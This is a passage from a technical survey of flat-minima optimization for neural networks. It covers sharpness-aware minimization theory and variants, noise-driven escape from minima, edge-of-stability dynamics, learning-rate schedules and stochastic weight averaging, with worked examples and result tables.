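That result applies to full-batch SAM, which uses the whole training set for both gradients. When each step computes both from a single random example, Wen and colleagues proved that SAM lowers the trace of the Hessian instead. At a point that fits the data exactly, one example's loss curves in only one direction, so its top eigenvalue equals its trace. Each step reduces the top eigenvalue for the example it draws, so over many steps SAM reduces the average of these eigenvalues, which is the trace for the whole training set.

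The proof does not extend to practical training, which lies between these two cases, because it relies on the gradient lining up with the steepest direction. Two groups of examples can have different steepest directions, and then no single set of weights lines up both gradients. The analysis also leaves out momentum, weight decay and normalisation layers. It is good evidence that SAM's rule can lower curvature without computing it, but it does not show which measure of curvature falls in an ordinary minibatch run.

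### Which minima SAM can stay near

A different approach is to ask whether an optimizer that starts close to a minimum will stay there. Full-batch gradient descent stays only if the top eigenvalue is below 2/η. Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, derived comparable conditions for SAM and for SGD with random perturbations. In their version of SAM, each curvature c acts as if it were

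c + (ρ/α)c²

where α is a constant that stands in for the length of the gradient. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent tolerates curvatures up to 20. With ρ = 0.05 and α = 1, the limit for SAM is about 12.4. Random perturbations leave SGD's threshold where it was and only speed up the escape from minima that were already unstable, which fits their poor results in the experiments with random noise.

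With minibatches, the conditions also depend on how closely the steep directions of different examples align, which Chang and Khanna call coherence. If each of n examples has one steep direction, all with equal curvature, coherence is 1 when the directions are perpendicular to each other and n when they are identical. For a given top eigenvalue, higher coherence makes a minimum more stable. In a two-layer network, a solution that memorises each example with a separate neuron has low coherence, so SAM should leave it more readily than one that uses features common to many examples.

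Treating α as constant is a serious simplification. The real gradient shrinks near a minimum, so ρ/‖g‖ grows without limit and SAM cannot settle exactly at any minimum, however flat. Very close to a minimum, Bartlett and colleagues' description of SAM bouncing endlessly is more accurate. The stability analysis is more useful for ranking minima than for predicting exact thresholds.

### Measured curvature

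Foret and colleagues checked whether SAM lowers curvature in a real network by estimating the Hessian's eigenvalues for a WideResNet as it trained on CIFAR-10. They left out batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's internal values, because it makes the Hessian hard to interpret.

| Epoch | Top eigenvalue with SGD | Top eigenvalue with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.9 | 18.6 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 8.9 |
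| 300 | 24.2 | 1.0 |

The SGD and SAM runs were fairly close at epoch 50. After that, the top eigenvalue nearly doubled with SGD and fell by almost 90% with SAM, as one would expect from a slow drift along the valley floor. At epoch 300, the top eigenvalue was 11.4 times the fifth largest with SGD and 2.6 times with SAM, so SGD's minimum had a few directions with much higher curvature than the rest.

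This result comes from a single network on a small dataset, and raw eigenvalues depend on how the weights are scaled. The difference is still large enough to confirm that the update can lower curvature as the theory predicts, but it doesn't establish whether lower curvature causes better test accuracy.

### m-sharpness

In practice SAM computes a separate perturbation for each minibatch, or for each processor's share of one. This procedure targets a quantity that Foret and colleagues named m-sharpness. To compute it, one divides the data into groups of m examples, finds the largest rise in each group's loss within a distance ρ of the current weights, and averages the results.

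The group size m matters because gradients from different examples partly cancel when averaged, so larger groups give a lower measure of sharpness. Suppose two examples have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, so a shared perturbation of length ρ raises the average loss by about 0.71ρ. If each example has its own perturbation of that length, each loss rises by about ρ.

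Foret and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with m set to 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, and smaller values tended to give lower test error. Sharpness measured on smaller groups also better predicted the generalisation gap in two sets of trained networks from a public competition. Using smaller groups suited large-scale training, because processors that compute their own perturbations have less to communicate. Going below one processor's share of the batch slows training, because the processor then has to work through its groups one after another.

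Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, traced the effect to the variation between examples' gradients. Their clearest result is for unnormalised SAM, whose perturbation is ρg, without the division by the gradient's length. The average squared length of a gradient computed on m random examples is

‖∇L‖² + tr(V)/m

where V is the covariance matrix of the individual examples' gradients and tr(V), its trace, is their total variance. Luo and colleagues showed that unnormalised SAM behaves approximately as if it were minimising the training loss plus ρ/2 times this quantity. Going from m = 128 to m = 16 makes the penalty on the variance eight times as strong. With a perturbation computed on the whole training set, that penalty disappears.

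It also disappears when the perturbation comes from a different random minibatch, because the noise in the two gradients is then unrelated. This explains why Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that SAM helped only marginally when the uphill step used other examples.

For standard SAM, the penalty is ρ times the average length of the gradient on m examples. That average has no simple formula, but it lies between ‖∇L‖ and the square root of the expression above. Luo and colleagues proved that this average rises as m falls if the gradients follow a log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian.

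Near a minimum, V is close to the Hessian for the losses that classifiers normally use, so penalising the variance of the gradients is roughly the same as penalising the Hessian's trace. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' result for single examples. To test the prediction, Luo and colleagues started training from a known bad minimum, with a learning rate at which SGD has difficulty escaping. As m fell, the variance of the gradients dropped further and SAM escaped sooner.

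Dauphin and colleagues had gained little from penalising the Hessian's trace directly, but penalising the trace of its Gauss-Newton part raised ImageNet accuracy. The variance of the gradients, like the Gauss-Newton matrix, involves only first derivatives of the network's output, so it may be closer to the Gauss-Newton penalty than to the Hessian one. Luo and colleagues did not test whether it is.

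### Failure to converge at a fixed radius

The bouncing that drives the drift also prevents SAM from converging fully. On the one-weight loss Cx²/2 with a learning rate of 1/C, plain gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step. SAM computes the gradient C(x + ρ) at x + ρ, for positive x, and applies it from x, which takes the weight to −ρ. From then on the weight alternates between −ρ and ρ, and the gradient's length never falls below Cρ.

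Adly and Le (2026), in *Stationarity Floors and Vanishing Perturbations in Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, call this level a stationarity floor. They prove that full-batch SAM with a small enough learning rate brings the gradient's length down to any level above Cρ, for any smooth loss whose gradient changes by at most C per unit of distance. The example shows that no general guarantee can go lower. They credit Si and Yun (2023) with finding earlier that SAM's convergence bounds for non-convex losses contain a leftover term of order C²ρ² that cannot be removed in general.

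Adly and Le's remedy is to clip the radius, so that the perturbation becomes proportional to the gradient once the gradient is small. On the Rosenbrock function, a standard two-variable test problem with a curved valley, plain gradient descent reduced the gradient's length to 10⁻⁸ after 87,228 gradient computations. A clipped method needed 174,433 to reach the same length. With standard SAM, the gradient's length was still 0.0033 after 800,001 computations.

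In the two-weight valley, however, the drift along the floor depends on the perturbation keeping its length. If the perturbation shrinks with the gradient, the weights can converge fully, but the drift fades as they approach the floor, and they stop before reaching a = b. Adly and Le do not claim that clipped SAM finds flatter minima. They cite work by Dai, Ahn and Sra, which found that dividing by the gradient's length can keep SAM moving along a set of minima.

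The floor is less of a problem in ordinary training than in the worst case, because practitioners lower the learning rate at the end. On the quadratic surface with curvatures of 10 and 1, Bartlett and colleagues' formula gives a final gradient length of 0.125 at a learning rate of 0.04, and about 0.010 at 0.004.

Most of the theory above also assumes that the loss has a minimum. The logistic loss, a standard loss for two-class problems, may not have one. Once a classifier labels every example correctly, scaling up its outputs always lowers the loss, so the weights can grow forever. *Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) studies this case in networks where each input's overall weight is a product of one factor per layer, as in the valley example. With one layer, SAM's weights end up pointing in the same direction as gradient descent's.

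With two layers, SAM and gradient descent can take different paths, even with a single training example whose two features have values 1 and 2. Gradient descent comes to rely on the larger feature. From some starting points, SAM relied on the smaller feature or shrank both weights towards zero. Standard SAM runs that reach zero loss eventually settle in gradient descent's direction, but they can rely on minor features for a long time first, which an analysis of only the end of training would miss. Moon and colleagues attribute this reliance on minor features to SAM's division by the gradient's length.

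### Two repairs to the perturbation

SAM's perturbed point is often some way from the true worst case, and two methods from 2026 try to correct this in different ways. Chen and Zhou's method, XSAM, searches for a better direction. It measures the loss at 20 to 40 points in the plane that contains SAM's perturbation and its second gradient, all at a fixed distance from the current weights, and then steps away from the point with the highest loss. The best angle changes slowly, so XSAM repeats the search only once per epoch. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 took 2.43 hours with XSAM, compared with 2.40 with SAM.

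In nine comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, XSAM's accuracy was 0.15 to 1.01 percentage points higher than SAM's. On ImageNet, XSAM reached 77.22% and SAM reached 77.04%. Going from one uphill step to four on CIFAR-100 raised XSAM's accuracy from 81.27% to 81.37% but lowered SAM's from 80.93% to 80.65%. A more faithful search seems to help, but in most of these tests standard SAM already provided most of the improvement over SGD.

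LE-SAM, a variant from Wang and colleagues, keeps SAM's direction but sets the radius to σ/‖g‖, which fixes the slope's contribution to the rise in loss at σ. Because σ is constant, this contribution doesn't affect the update, and curvature becomes the main influence. LE-SAM's accuracy was 1.34 to 1.49 points higher than SAM's on three networks trained on CIFAR-100, and 0.71 and 0.77 points higher on two trained on ImageNet. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the top eigenvalue and trace of the Hessian were also lower than with SAM.

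LE-SAM enlarges the perturbation as the gradient shrinks, the opposite of Adly and Le's clipping. This strengthens the drift but also the bouncing, so Wang and colleagues cap the radius and reduce σ to zero over the last epochs.

Neither paper compares its method with the other's, and their SAM baselines differ. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, SAM reached 80.93% accuracy in Chen and Zhou's tests and 80.17% in Wang and colleagues'. This 0.76-point difference is larger than XSAM's gain over SAM on the same task and more than half of LE-SAM's gain, so the published figures cannot show which repair is better.

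### Applying SAM only late in training

If SAM lowers curvature mainly once the weights are near a valley floor, using it earlier may be unnecessary. Zhou and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAM is effective mainly in the late stage of training. Wang and colleagues cite that finding and ran a similar test, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with SGD for 160 epochs and then with SAM for the last 40. The final accuracy differed only slightly from that of a run that used SAM throughout. A SAM epoch takes about twice as much computation as an SGD epoch, so the late switch reduces the total from about 400 SGD epochs' worth to about 240. Using SAM only during the annealing phase of language-model pretraining applies the same idea.

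Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the size of the gradients, which hide the curvature term until late in training. Wen and colleagues' two-phase account would also predict it, because the drift begins only near the floor. But Foret and colleagues found that SAM's top eigenvalue was already less than a third of SGD's after one epoch, which complicates both explanations. SAM can evidently affect curvature early, but final accuracy hardly depended on this early effect in Wang and colleagues' test.

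LE-SAM without its cap and its final reduction of σ gave substantially lower accuracy when training switched to it at epoch 160 than when training used it from the start. The benefit of switching late may therefore be specific to SAM's fixed radius.

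## How exploration-based optimizers reach flat regions

Exploration-based optimizers reach flat regions through several mechanisms. Random noise can push the weights over the barrier around a sharp minimum, and rare, very large jumps can do so in far fewer steps. A large learning rate can make a sharp minimum unstable, so the weights leave it even without noise. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) instead averages the weights from many points late in a run. None of these methods searches for a worst-case perturbation as SAM does, and they do not all favour the same kind of flatness.

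### Escape by ordinary noise

Suppose a ridge separates two valleys of the loss surface. Gradient descent with small steps goes to the bottom of the valley it starts in and stays there. If the updates are noisy, a run of pushes in the same direction can eventually carry the weights over the lowest point of the ridge.

Langevin dynamics, a model from physics, adds such noise deliberately:

w_new = w − η · ∇L(w) + √(2ηD) · ξ

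Here ξ is a vector of independent Gaussian noise, drawn afresh at each step, and D sets the noise strength. In *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) derived the average time this process takes to leave a minimum when the noise is weak. This time is proportional to exp(ΔL/D), where ΔL is the height of the barrier above the minimum. Curvature has a much smaller effect. With a single weight and equal barriers, ten times the curvature makes escape only about 3.2 (√10) times faster, whatever the value of D. Langevin noise therefore mostly favours deep minima over shallow ones.

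Minibatch noise is different because its strength depends on where the weights are. Near a minimum, its covariance is approximately H/B, the Hessian divided by the batch size. Xie and colleagues compared the entries of the two matrices in a small network trained on MNIST and found a correlation of up to 0.999. The noise is therefore strongest in the directions where the loss curves most, and the escape time is proportional to

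exp[(2BΔL/η) · (s/h₁ + (1 − s)/h₂)]

where h₁ is the curvature at the minimum along the escape path, h₂ is the size of the downward curvature at the top of the barrier, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. The table gives this factor for a batch size of 100, a barrier of 0.001, h₂ = 1 and s = 0.5.

| Learning rate | Sharp minimum (h₁ = 10) | Flat minimum (h₁ = 1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
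| 0.1 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 60,000 | 490 million | 8,100 |

Lowering the learning rate tenfold strengthens the preference for the flat minimum, but it also makes escape from the sharp one 20,000 times slower. A tenfold larger batch would have the same effect, because the exponent depends on batch size and learning rate only through their ratio. This could explain Keskar and colleagues' finding that large-batch runs end in sharp minima, because those runs would need far too many steps to escape.

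The exponential slowdown also holds beyond this formula. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) proves matching upper and lower bounds on the average number of steps SGD takes to reach the lowest minimum. The bounds apply to light-tailed noise, meaning noise whose large values are at least as rare as under a Gaussian distribution. The average is roughly exp(E/η), where E depends on the barriers and the noise. Halving the learning rate η squares that number, so 20,000 steps would become 400 million.

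In a test of the formula on a two-weight function with three minima, SGD was run 500 times at each of several learning rates η. The logarithm of the average time rose almost linearly with 1/η, with a slope close to the predicted one. The worst trap on the surface determined the average time, because runs that started in the middle valley sometimes fell first into the valley on the wrong side, which took the longest to climb out of.

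Azizian and colleagues' result concerns the lowest minimum, which need not be the flattest, and Xie and colleagues' formula assumes bowl-shaped minima and slow escapes. Despite these limits, both results imply that if the noise is light-tailed and the learning rate is small, escapes take too long to explain why SGD reaches flat minima in an ordinary run. Either the noise has occasional extreme values, or the learning rates in real training are too large for this theory to apply.

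### Heavy-tailed noise with clipping

*Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (Wang and Rhee, 2025) explored the first possibility. With heavy-tailed noise, the probability of a value larger than x falls only as a power of x, roughly x^(−α). At α = 1.5, a value 100 times as large is 1,000 times as rare. Under a Gaussian distribution, such a value would practically never occur.

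Researchers disagree about whether minibatch noise is naturally like this. Şimşekli and colleagues argued in 2019 that it is. Xie and colleagues objected that this analysis had pooled the gradients of all the weights as if they came from one distribution. When they compared gradients across minibatches instead, the noise looked Gaussian for batches of more than 16 examples. Wang and Rhee avoid the dispute by adding heavy-tailed noise themselves. Their update is

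w_new = w − clip(η · [g₁ + Z · (g₂ − g_large)])

where g₁ and g₂ are gradients on small batches and g_large is the gradient on a large one. The difference g₂ − g_large estimates the noise in a small-batch gradient, and Z is a heavy-tailed random number that occasionally makes this noise enormous. Clipping shortens any step longer than a set length b to exactly b and leaves shorter steps alone.

Clipping makes the width of a minimum matter because the weights then need several jumps to leave a wide one. Without clipping, one extreme jump can take the weights out of any minimum, and Wang and Rhee proved that they keep visiting all the minima. Wang and Rhee define the width J of a minimum as the smallest number of jumps, each no longer than b, that can take the weights out of its attraction field, the set of points from which gradient descent with tiny steps leads back to that minimum. In one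 dimension, J is the distance to the nearest edge of the field divided by b and rounded up. With b = 0.5, J is 1 if the edge is 0.2 away and 3 if it is 1.2 away.

The time to escape is then of the order of

(1/η)^(J(α − 1) + 1)

A rough argument with η = 0.01 and α = 1.5 explains the exponent. The learning rate multiplies the noise, so a large jump needs a noise value of about 1/η = 100, which occurs about once every (1/η)^α = 1,000 steps. This is the escape time for J = 1. If J = 3, the gradient pulls the weights back to the bottom within about 1/η = 100 steps of the first jump. The second jump has to come within that window, which happens about one time in ten, and so does the third. The escape therefore takes about 1,000 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 steps. These figures leave out constants that depend on the surface and the noise.

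At η = 0.001, the same formula gives about 32,000 steps for J = 1 and 32 million for J = 3, so the weights now stay in the wide minimum 1,000 times as long as in the narrow one, instead of 100 times. Wang and Rhee proved that, for a long enough run, the fraction of time the weights spend near the widest minima approaches one as the learning rate approaches zero. The required length grows as a power of 1/η, not exponentially.

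In one experiment, an optimizer started in a narrow minimum of a one-weight function with two wide and two narrow minima, and ran for 10 million steps. With clipped heavy-tailed noise, the weight spent nearly all its time near the wide minima. With Gaussian noise, it stayed trapped in narrow minima for extremely long periods.

The theorem does not apply directly to neural networks. It assumes a finite number of separate minima, but the minima of the two-weight valley L = (ab − 1)²/2 form a continuous curve, and those of overparameterised networks often form connected sets too. It also assumes noise in every direction, which minibatches cannot produce when there are more weights than training examples. J measures the distance to the edge of an attraction field rather than the curvature at the minimum, so a minimum can be wide in this sense and still be sharp.

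The experiments therefore matter more than the theorem for practical training. Wang and Rhee trained a small network on 1,200 images from FashionMNIST, a set of clothing photographs, after giving 200 of them random labels. They also trained a larger network, VGG11, on 25,000 images of house numbers from SVHN and on CIFAR-10. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs.

| Method | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
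|---|---|---|---|
| Large-batch SGD | 68.77% | 82.91% | 69.78% |
| Small-batch SGD | 68.91% | 85.89% | 74.53% |
| Small batches with clipping only | 68.38% | 85.97% | 74.15% |
| Small batches with heavy-tailed noise only | 52.52% | 30.51% | 40.09% |
| Both, with separate batches for g₁ and g₂ | 69.60% | 88.26% | 76.23% |
| Both, with the same batch for g₁ and g₂ | 70.03% | 88.18% | 75.49% |

Clipping alone changed little, and heavy-tailed noise alone ruined training. Together they beat small-batch SGD on all three tasks, by 0.7 to 2.4 percentage points. For the last 5,000 steps, the combined methods dropped the added noise and used large batches so the weights could settle.

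Wang and Rhee measured sharpness as the average change in training loss when they added small Gaussian noise to the final weights. Sharpness was lower than with small-batch SGD in five of the six cases. The exception was the same-batch version on CIFAR-10, which had a sharpness of 0.060 against 0.039 for small-batch SGD, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Its test accuracy was still about a point higher than SGD's.

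The gains also required more computation. On CIFAR-10, the separate-batch version processed 1,200 images per step, compared with 100 for small-batch SGD, and both methods took the same number of steps.

In a second experiment, Wang and Rhee stopped using the large batch and inserted a clipped heavy-tailed step after each step of Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. With three WideResNets, test accuracy rose by 1.10 to 1.58 points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.05 to 2.85 points on CIFAR-100. But each inserted step was also a gradient step on two more minibatches, with a learning rate of 0.1. They did not test ordinary SGD steps in place of the inserted ones, so some of the gain may have come from the extra descent. Neither experiment included SAM.

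### Large learning rates

Theories of noisy escape assume a learning rate η close to zero. In real training, the steps are often large enough to move the weights out of a sharp minimum without any noise. As in the earlier two-weight example, gradient descent overshoots the minimum by more with every step wherever the curvature exceeds 2/η.

On a surface with constant curvature above 2/η, where η is the learning rate, the weights would diverge. The two-weight valley L = (ab − 1)²/2 also has flatter minima, which the weights can reach. Suppose the learning rate is 0.6, so 2/η is 3.3, and the weights start at (2, 0.51), close to a minimum with a curvature of 4.25. They bounce from side to side, and the magnitude of the error ab − 1 grows from 0.02 to 0.79 over nine steps. Each step also multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², which is well below 1 once the error is large. The bouncing therefore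 moves the weights along the valley, and after about 15 steps they settle near a minimum with a curvature of about 2.5.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with gradients computed on the whole training set and tracked the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, a measure of curvature. It rose to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovered at or just above that value while the loss kept falling unevenly, a regime they named the edge of stability. Training kept pushing the curvature back up, so the weights did not jump to a flatter region and stay there.

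With steps so small that instability never set in, that upward push raised the top eigenvalue of one CIFAR-10 network from 6.3 to 2,227.6. The learning rate thus sets a limit on curvature, and lowering the rate raises the limit. When Cohen and colleagues cut the rate from 0.01 to about 0.0067, the top eigenvalue immediately began to climb from around 200 towards the new limit of 300. They say explicitly that they do not claim this eigenvalue is connected to generalisation.

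Damian and colleagues explained in 2023 how the curvature holds steady, and Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extended the explanation to minibatches. Let x be the displacement along the direction of steepest curvature, and y the amount by which the top eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. On average, one step changes them as follows:

x_new = −(1 + ηy) · x − ηζ

y_new = y + η · (r − kx²/2)

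Here r is the rate at which ordinary training raises the top eigenvalue, k is how strongly bouncing lowers it, and ζ is the gradient noise along x, with variance σ². Without noise, a positive y makes the bouncing grow. Once x² exceeds 2r/k, the bouncing lowers the top eigenvalue faster than training raises it. Then y turns negative, the bouncing dies down, and the cycle starts again. This keeps the top eigenvalue around 2/η.

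Noise shifts this balance. It adds η²σ² to the average of x² at every step, so the bouncing can stay at a steady size only if y is slightly negative. Setting the average of x² to 2r/k and solving for y gives

y = −ηkσ²/(4r)

Smaller batches have a larger σ², so they keep the top eigenvalue further below 2/η. Liao and colleagues report that this formula matched the gaps they measured in several kinds of network on CIFAR-10.

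*Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) had already identified batch sharpness as a quantity that does settle at 2/η under SGD. Batch sharpness is the curvature of each minibatch's loss along that minibatch's own gradient, averaged over minibatches. Suppose one example's loss is 10x²/2 and another's is 10y²/2. Their average has a curvature of 5 in every direction, but with a batch size of one, the curvature along each step is 10. In this example, single-example SGD therefore becomes unstable when the full loss is only half as sharp as full-batch gradient descent could tolerate. In the paper's experiments, mostly on subsets of CIFAR-10, batch sharpness rose to 2/η at every batch size tested, while the top eigenvalue of the full loss's Hessian stayed lower, especially with small batches.

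*Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026) found that with a momentum coefficient β, batch sharpness instead settles at 2(1 − β)/η for small batches and 2(1 + β)/η for large ones. With β = 0.9 and a learning rate η of 0.1, these levels are 2 and 38, compared with 20 for SGD without momentum. Plain SGD would reach the lower level with a learning rate of 1, which makes sense because with β = 0.9, each gradient contributes ten times its usual step in total.

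### Exploring first, then settling

If a high learning rate keeps the weights out of sharp regions, holding it high for longer should help. Iyer, Thejas and colleagues (2020), in *Wide-minima Density Hypothesis and the Explore-Exploit Learning Rate Schedule*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. They varied how many of those epochs used a learning rate of 0.1 and split the rest equally between 0.01 and 0.001. Following Keskar and colleagues, they measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a small box around the weights.

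| Epochs at a learning rate of 0.1 | Test accuracy | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.34% | 10.56 |
| 30 | 94.81% | 5.43 |
| 60 | 95.01% | 3.86 |
| 100 | 95.10% | 3.54 |

With the learning rate held at 0.1, the training loss stopped improving after about 50 epochs, but training longer at that rate still helped slightly. All the runs ended at a learning rate of 0.001, so they had the same final limit on curvature, and that limit cannot explain the threefold difference in sharpness. The early phase must have had a lasting effect on where the weights ended up.

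Training longer at a low learning rate did not make up for skipping the high-rate phase. After 10,000 epochs at 0.001, test accuracy was only 93.9%. The number of epochs multiplied by the learning rate is 10 for that run, the same as for 100 epochs at 0.1. If only the total movement downhill mattered, the two runs should have done about equally well, so step size seems to matter.

Iyer and colleagues explain their results by proposing that wide minima are much rarer than narrow ones. At a high learning rate, the weights keep leaving narrow minima until they happen to find a wide one, which takes time. They also note that one of 50 runs with only 30 high-rate epochs reached 95.24%, which is consistent with finding a wide minimum early by luck. One run is weak evidence, and nobody counted the minima. The proposal is also in tension with the argument that flat minima are easier to find because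 they fill far more of the space. Both can be true only if narrow minima are numerous enough to make up for their smaller size.

The resulting schedule keeps the learning rate constant for a set period, then lowers it linearly to zero. On ImageNet, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.87% with the usual stepwise schedule to 76.71%. A linear decrease from the start reached 76.54%, so most of the improvement did not depend on a separate exploration phase. The phase mattered more in short runs. On an English–German translation task, the schedule matched the quality of the original 70-epoch run in 30 epochs.

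### Methods between the two approaches

Some methods combine random movement with an explicit calculation about the neighbourhood of the weights. Chaudhari and colleagues introduced one of the first, Entropy-SGD, in 2017. It tries to maximise

∫ exp(−L(w′) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w′‖²) dw′

which is large when many points w′ near the current weights w have low loss. The number γ sets how quickly the contribution of distant points fades. At a zero-loss minimum with curvatures of 10 and 1 and γ = 1, the integral is proportional to 1/√(11 × 2) = 0.21. If both curvatures were 1, it would be 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5. Unlike SAM's maximum, this measure takes every direction into account.

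Computing the integral exactly is impossible for a large network, so Entropy-SGD approximates it by sampling. From the current weights, it takes several Langevin steps with an added pull towards the starting point, averages the positions visited, and moves the weights towards that average. It uses noise to examine one neighbourhood rather than to cross the loss surface, which makes it closer to SAM than to the other methods. Bruno, Hwang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* that the additional variables double the memory needed.

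Their own method needs only one gradient per step:

w_new = w − η · ∇L(w + e) + √(2ηD) · ξ

The perturbation e is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, and the last term is ordinary Langevin noise. On average, taking gradients at the perturbed weights minimises approximately L + (s²/2) · tr(H), the loss plus a penalty on the Hessian's trace. The Langevin noise is meant to move the weights between regions of this modified surface. The formula s = D^0.275 links the two kinds of noise, so D is the only additional setting to tune.

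Bruno and colleagues proved that the distribution of the weights approaches one that favours low loss and a low trace. But the constants in their error bounds grow exponentially with the number of weights, so the bounds are of little use for a network with millions of weights.

In their tests, the method roughly matched SAM at about half the cost. They trained a ResNet-34 on versions of CIFAR with labelling mistakes:

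| Method | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-100N | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 89.31% | 58.47% | 22.0 |
| SAM | 91.53% | 59.18% | 41.3 |
| Flatness-aware Langevin dynamics | 91.37% | 61.51% | 23.7 |

This is surprising, because both Andriushchenko and Flammarion and Dauphin and colleagues had found that random perturbations help very little. The mislabelled data or the added Langevin noise may explain the difference. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, Bruno and colleagues scored the probabilities that a ResNet-18 assigned to the right classes (lower is better). SGD scored 0.205, Entropy-SGD 0.184, SAM 0.166 and their own method 0.144.

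The difference between random and worst-case perturbations is in fact one of degree. Gong and Li (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Sharpness-Aware Learning with Exponential Tilting*, study an objective, which they credit to Li and colleagues, that connects the two:

F_t(w) = (1/t) · log(average of exp(t · L(w + e)))

The average is over random perturbations e. As t approaches zero, F_t becomes the average loss around w. As t grows, the exponential gives more weight to the highest losses, and F_t approaches the maximum, which is SAM's objective. If two perturbations are equally likely and give losses of 0.05 and 0.005, F_t is 0.0275 for t near zero, 0.0432 at t = 100 and 0.0493 at t = 1,000.

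The type of flatness favoured depends on t. For Gaussian perturbations of scale ρ around a minimum, a small reduction in a curvature c lowers the penalty by an amount proportional to 1/(1 − tρ²c). At t = 0 this factor is the same for every direction, so the penalty depends only on the trace of the Hessian. With ρ = 0.1, t = 9 and curvatures of 10 and 1, the factors are 10 and 1.1, so reducing the larger curvature slightly lowers the penalty about nine times as much as reducing the smaller one by the same amount.

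Gong and Li minimise this objective without computing gradients, which saves memory when fine-tuning large models. Their algorithm measures the loss at random pairs of points on opposite sides of the current weights and moves away from the points with higher loss. They report better results than with untilted gradient-free methods on classification, multiple-choice questions and text generation. Although the algorithm samples randomly, it is more a softened form of SAM than an exploration method, because it penalises the highest losses around the current weights.

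### How these methods differ from SAM

| Method | Gradients per step | What favours flat regions | Extra settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | Two | Using the gradient from a nearby point with higher loss | Perturbation radius ρ |
| SGD with a large learning rate | One | Instability where curvature is high, together with minibatch noise | Length of the high-rate phase |
| Clipped heavy-tailed SGD | One or two on small batches and one on a large batch | The number of jumps needed to leave a minimum | Clipping length, tail index, noise scale and when to stop the noise |
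| Entropy-SGD | One for each sampling step | Moving towards the average of nearby low-loss points | γ, the number of sampling steps and their noise |
| Flatness-aware Langevin dynamics | One | Using gradients at randomly perturbed weights | D |

SAM needs a base optimizer, which has its own learning rate and minibatch noise, so a SAM run also explores. In Chang and Khanna's analysis, SAM's perturbation lowers the highest curvature at which gradient descent stays stable for a given learning rate. Comparing SAM with SGD therefore measures what the perturbation adds to existing exploration.

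Wang and Rhee see SAM's limited search range as its main weakness. Existing theory shows that SAM can find flatter weights within one attraction field, but not that it can move efficiently between separate fields and pick the flattest. For example, Wen and colleagues proved that SAM drifts towards lower curvature along a connected surface of minima. Bruno and colleagues also call SAM inherently local, though they cite a 2024 analysis by Gatmiry and colleagues as an exception to the lack of global guarantees.

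Wang and Rhee proved global reach for their own method under the assumptions described earlier, but they only conjecture that SAM is slow to cross between attraction fields, calling this "likely" in a footnote. They reason that SAM behaves like a process with Gaussian noise when the learning rate is small, and that such a process takes exponentially long to leave any attraction field.

That is plausible for very small learning rates. At ordinary ones, SAM can also leave a sharp minimum through instability, which doesn't depend on a chance run of noise. Chang and Khanna's lower threshold suggests that SAM does this more readily than SGD. Luo and colleagues' experiment also supports this. SAM left a minimum that SGD had difficulty escaping, and it left sooner when each perturbation was computed from a smaller group of examples.

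Slow crossing might also matter less than it appears. Two minima can have separate attraction fields but share a basin, a region in which straight lines between points never cross high loss. If the rise between them is slight, light-tailed noise would carry the weights across quickly, because the escape time depends exponentially on the height of the barrier.

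## Weight averaging and SAM compared on the same tasks

Basins matter most for stochastic weight averaging (SWA), because averaging sets of weights is useful only if the loss is low between them. SWA explores one basin at a fairly high learning rate, then averages the weights it visited. This takes little more compute than ordinary training, so the practical question is whether SAM's second gradient achieves anything that averaging does not.

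### How SWA works

Averaging the positions of an SGD run is an idea from the late 1980s. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, adapted it to neural networks:

1. Train as usual for about three quarters of the planned epochs.
2. Continue with a constant learning rate, or with one that falls steadily within each cycle of a few epochs and then jumps back up.
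3. Save the weights after every epoch if the rate is constant, or at the end of every cycle if it is not.
4. Average the saved weights.
5. If the network uses batch normalisation, run the training data through the averaged network once to recompute the statistics those layers need.

The average can be updated as training proceeds. After n saved sets, the next set w changes it to

w_avg = (n · w_avg + w)/(n + 1)

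The training steps never use the averaged weights, so each step still needs only one gradient. Averaging adds at most one weighted sum per epoch and requires memory for a second copy of the weights.

### Why the average is nearer the middle

At a constant learning rate, gradient noise keeps the weights moving around the centre of the basin, where the loss is lowest. If each of a million weights is typically 0.001 from its value at the centre, the whole vector is about √1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1 away. Almost every position in the run is about this far out, because so many small deviations add up to nearly the same total each time, so SGD circles the centre without reaching it. The average of 25 independent positions is 1/√25 = 0.2 away, and on a bowl-shaped surface its excess loss is 25 times smaller than that of a single position. Positions from neighbouring epochs are not fully independent,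 so the real gain is smaller.

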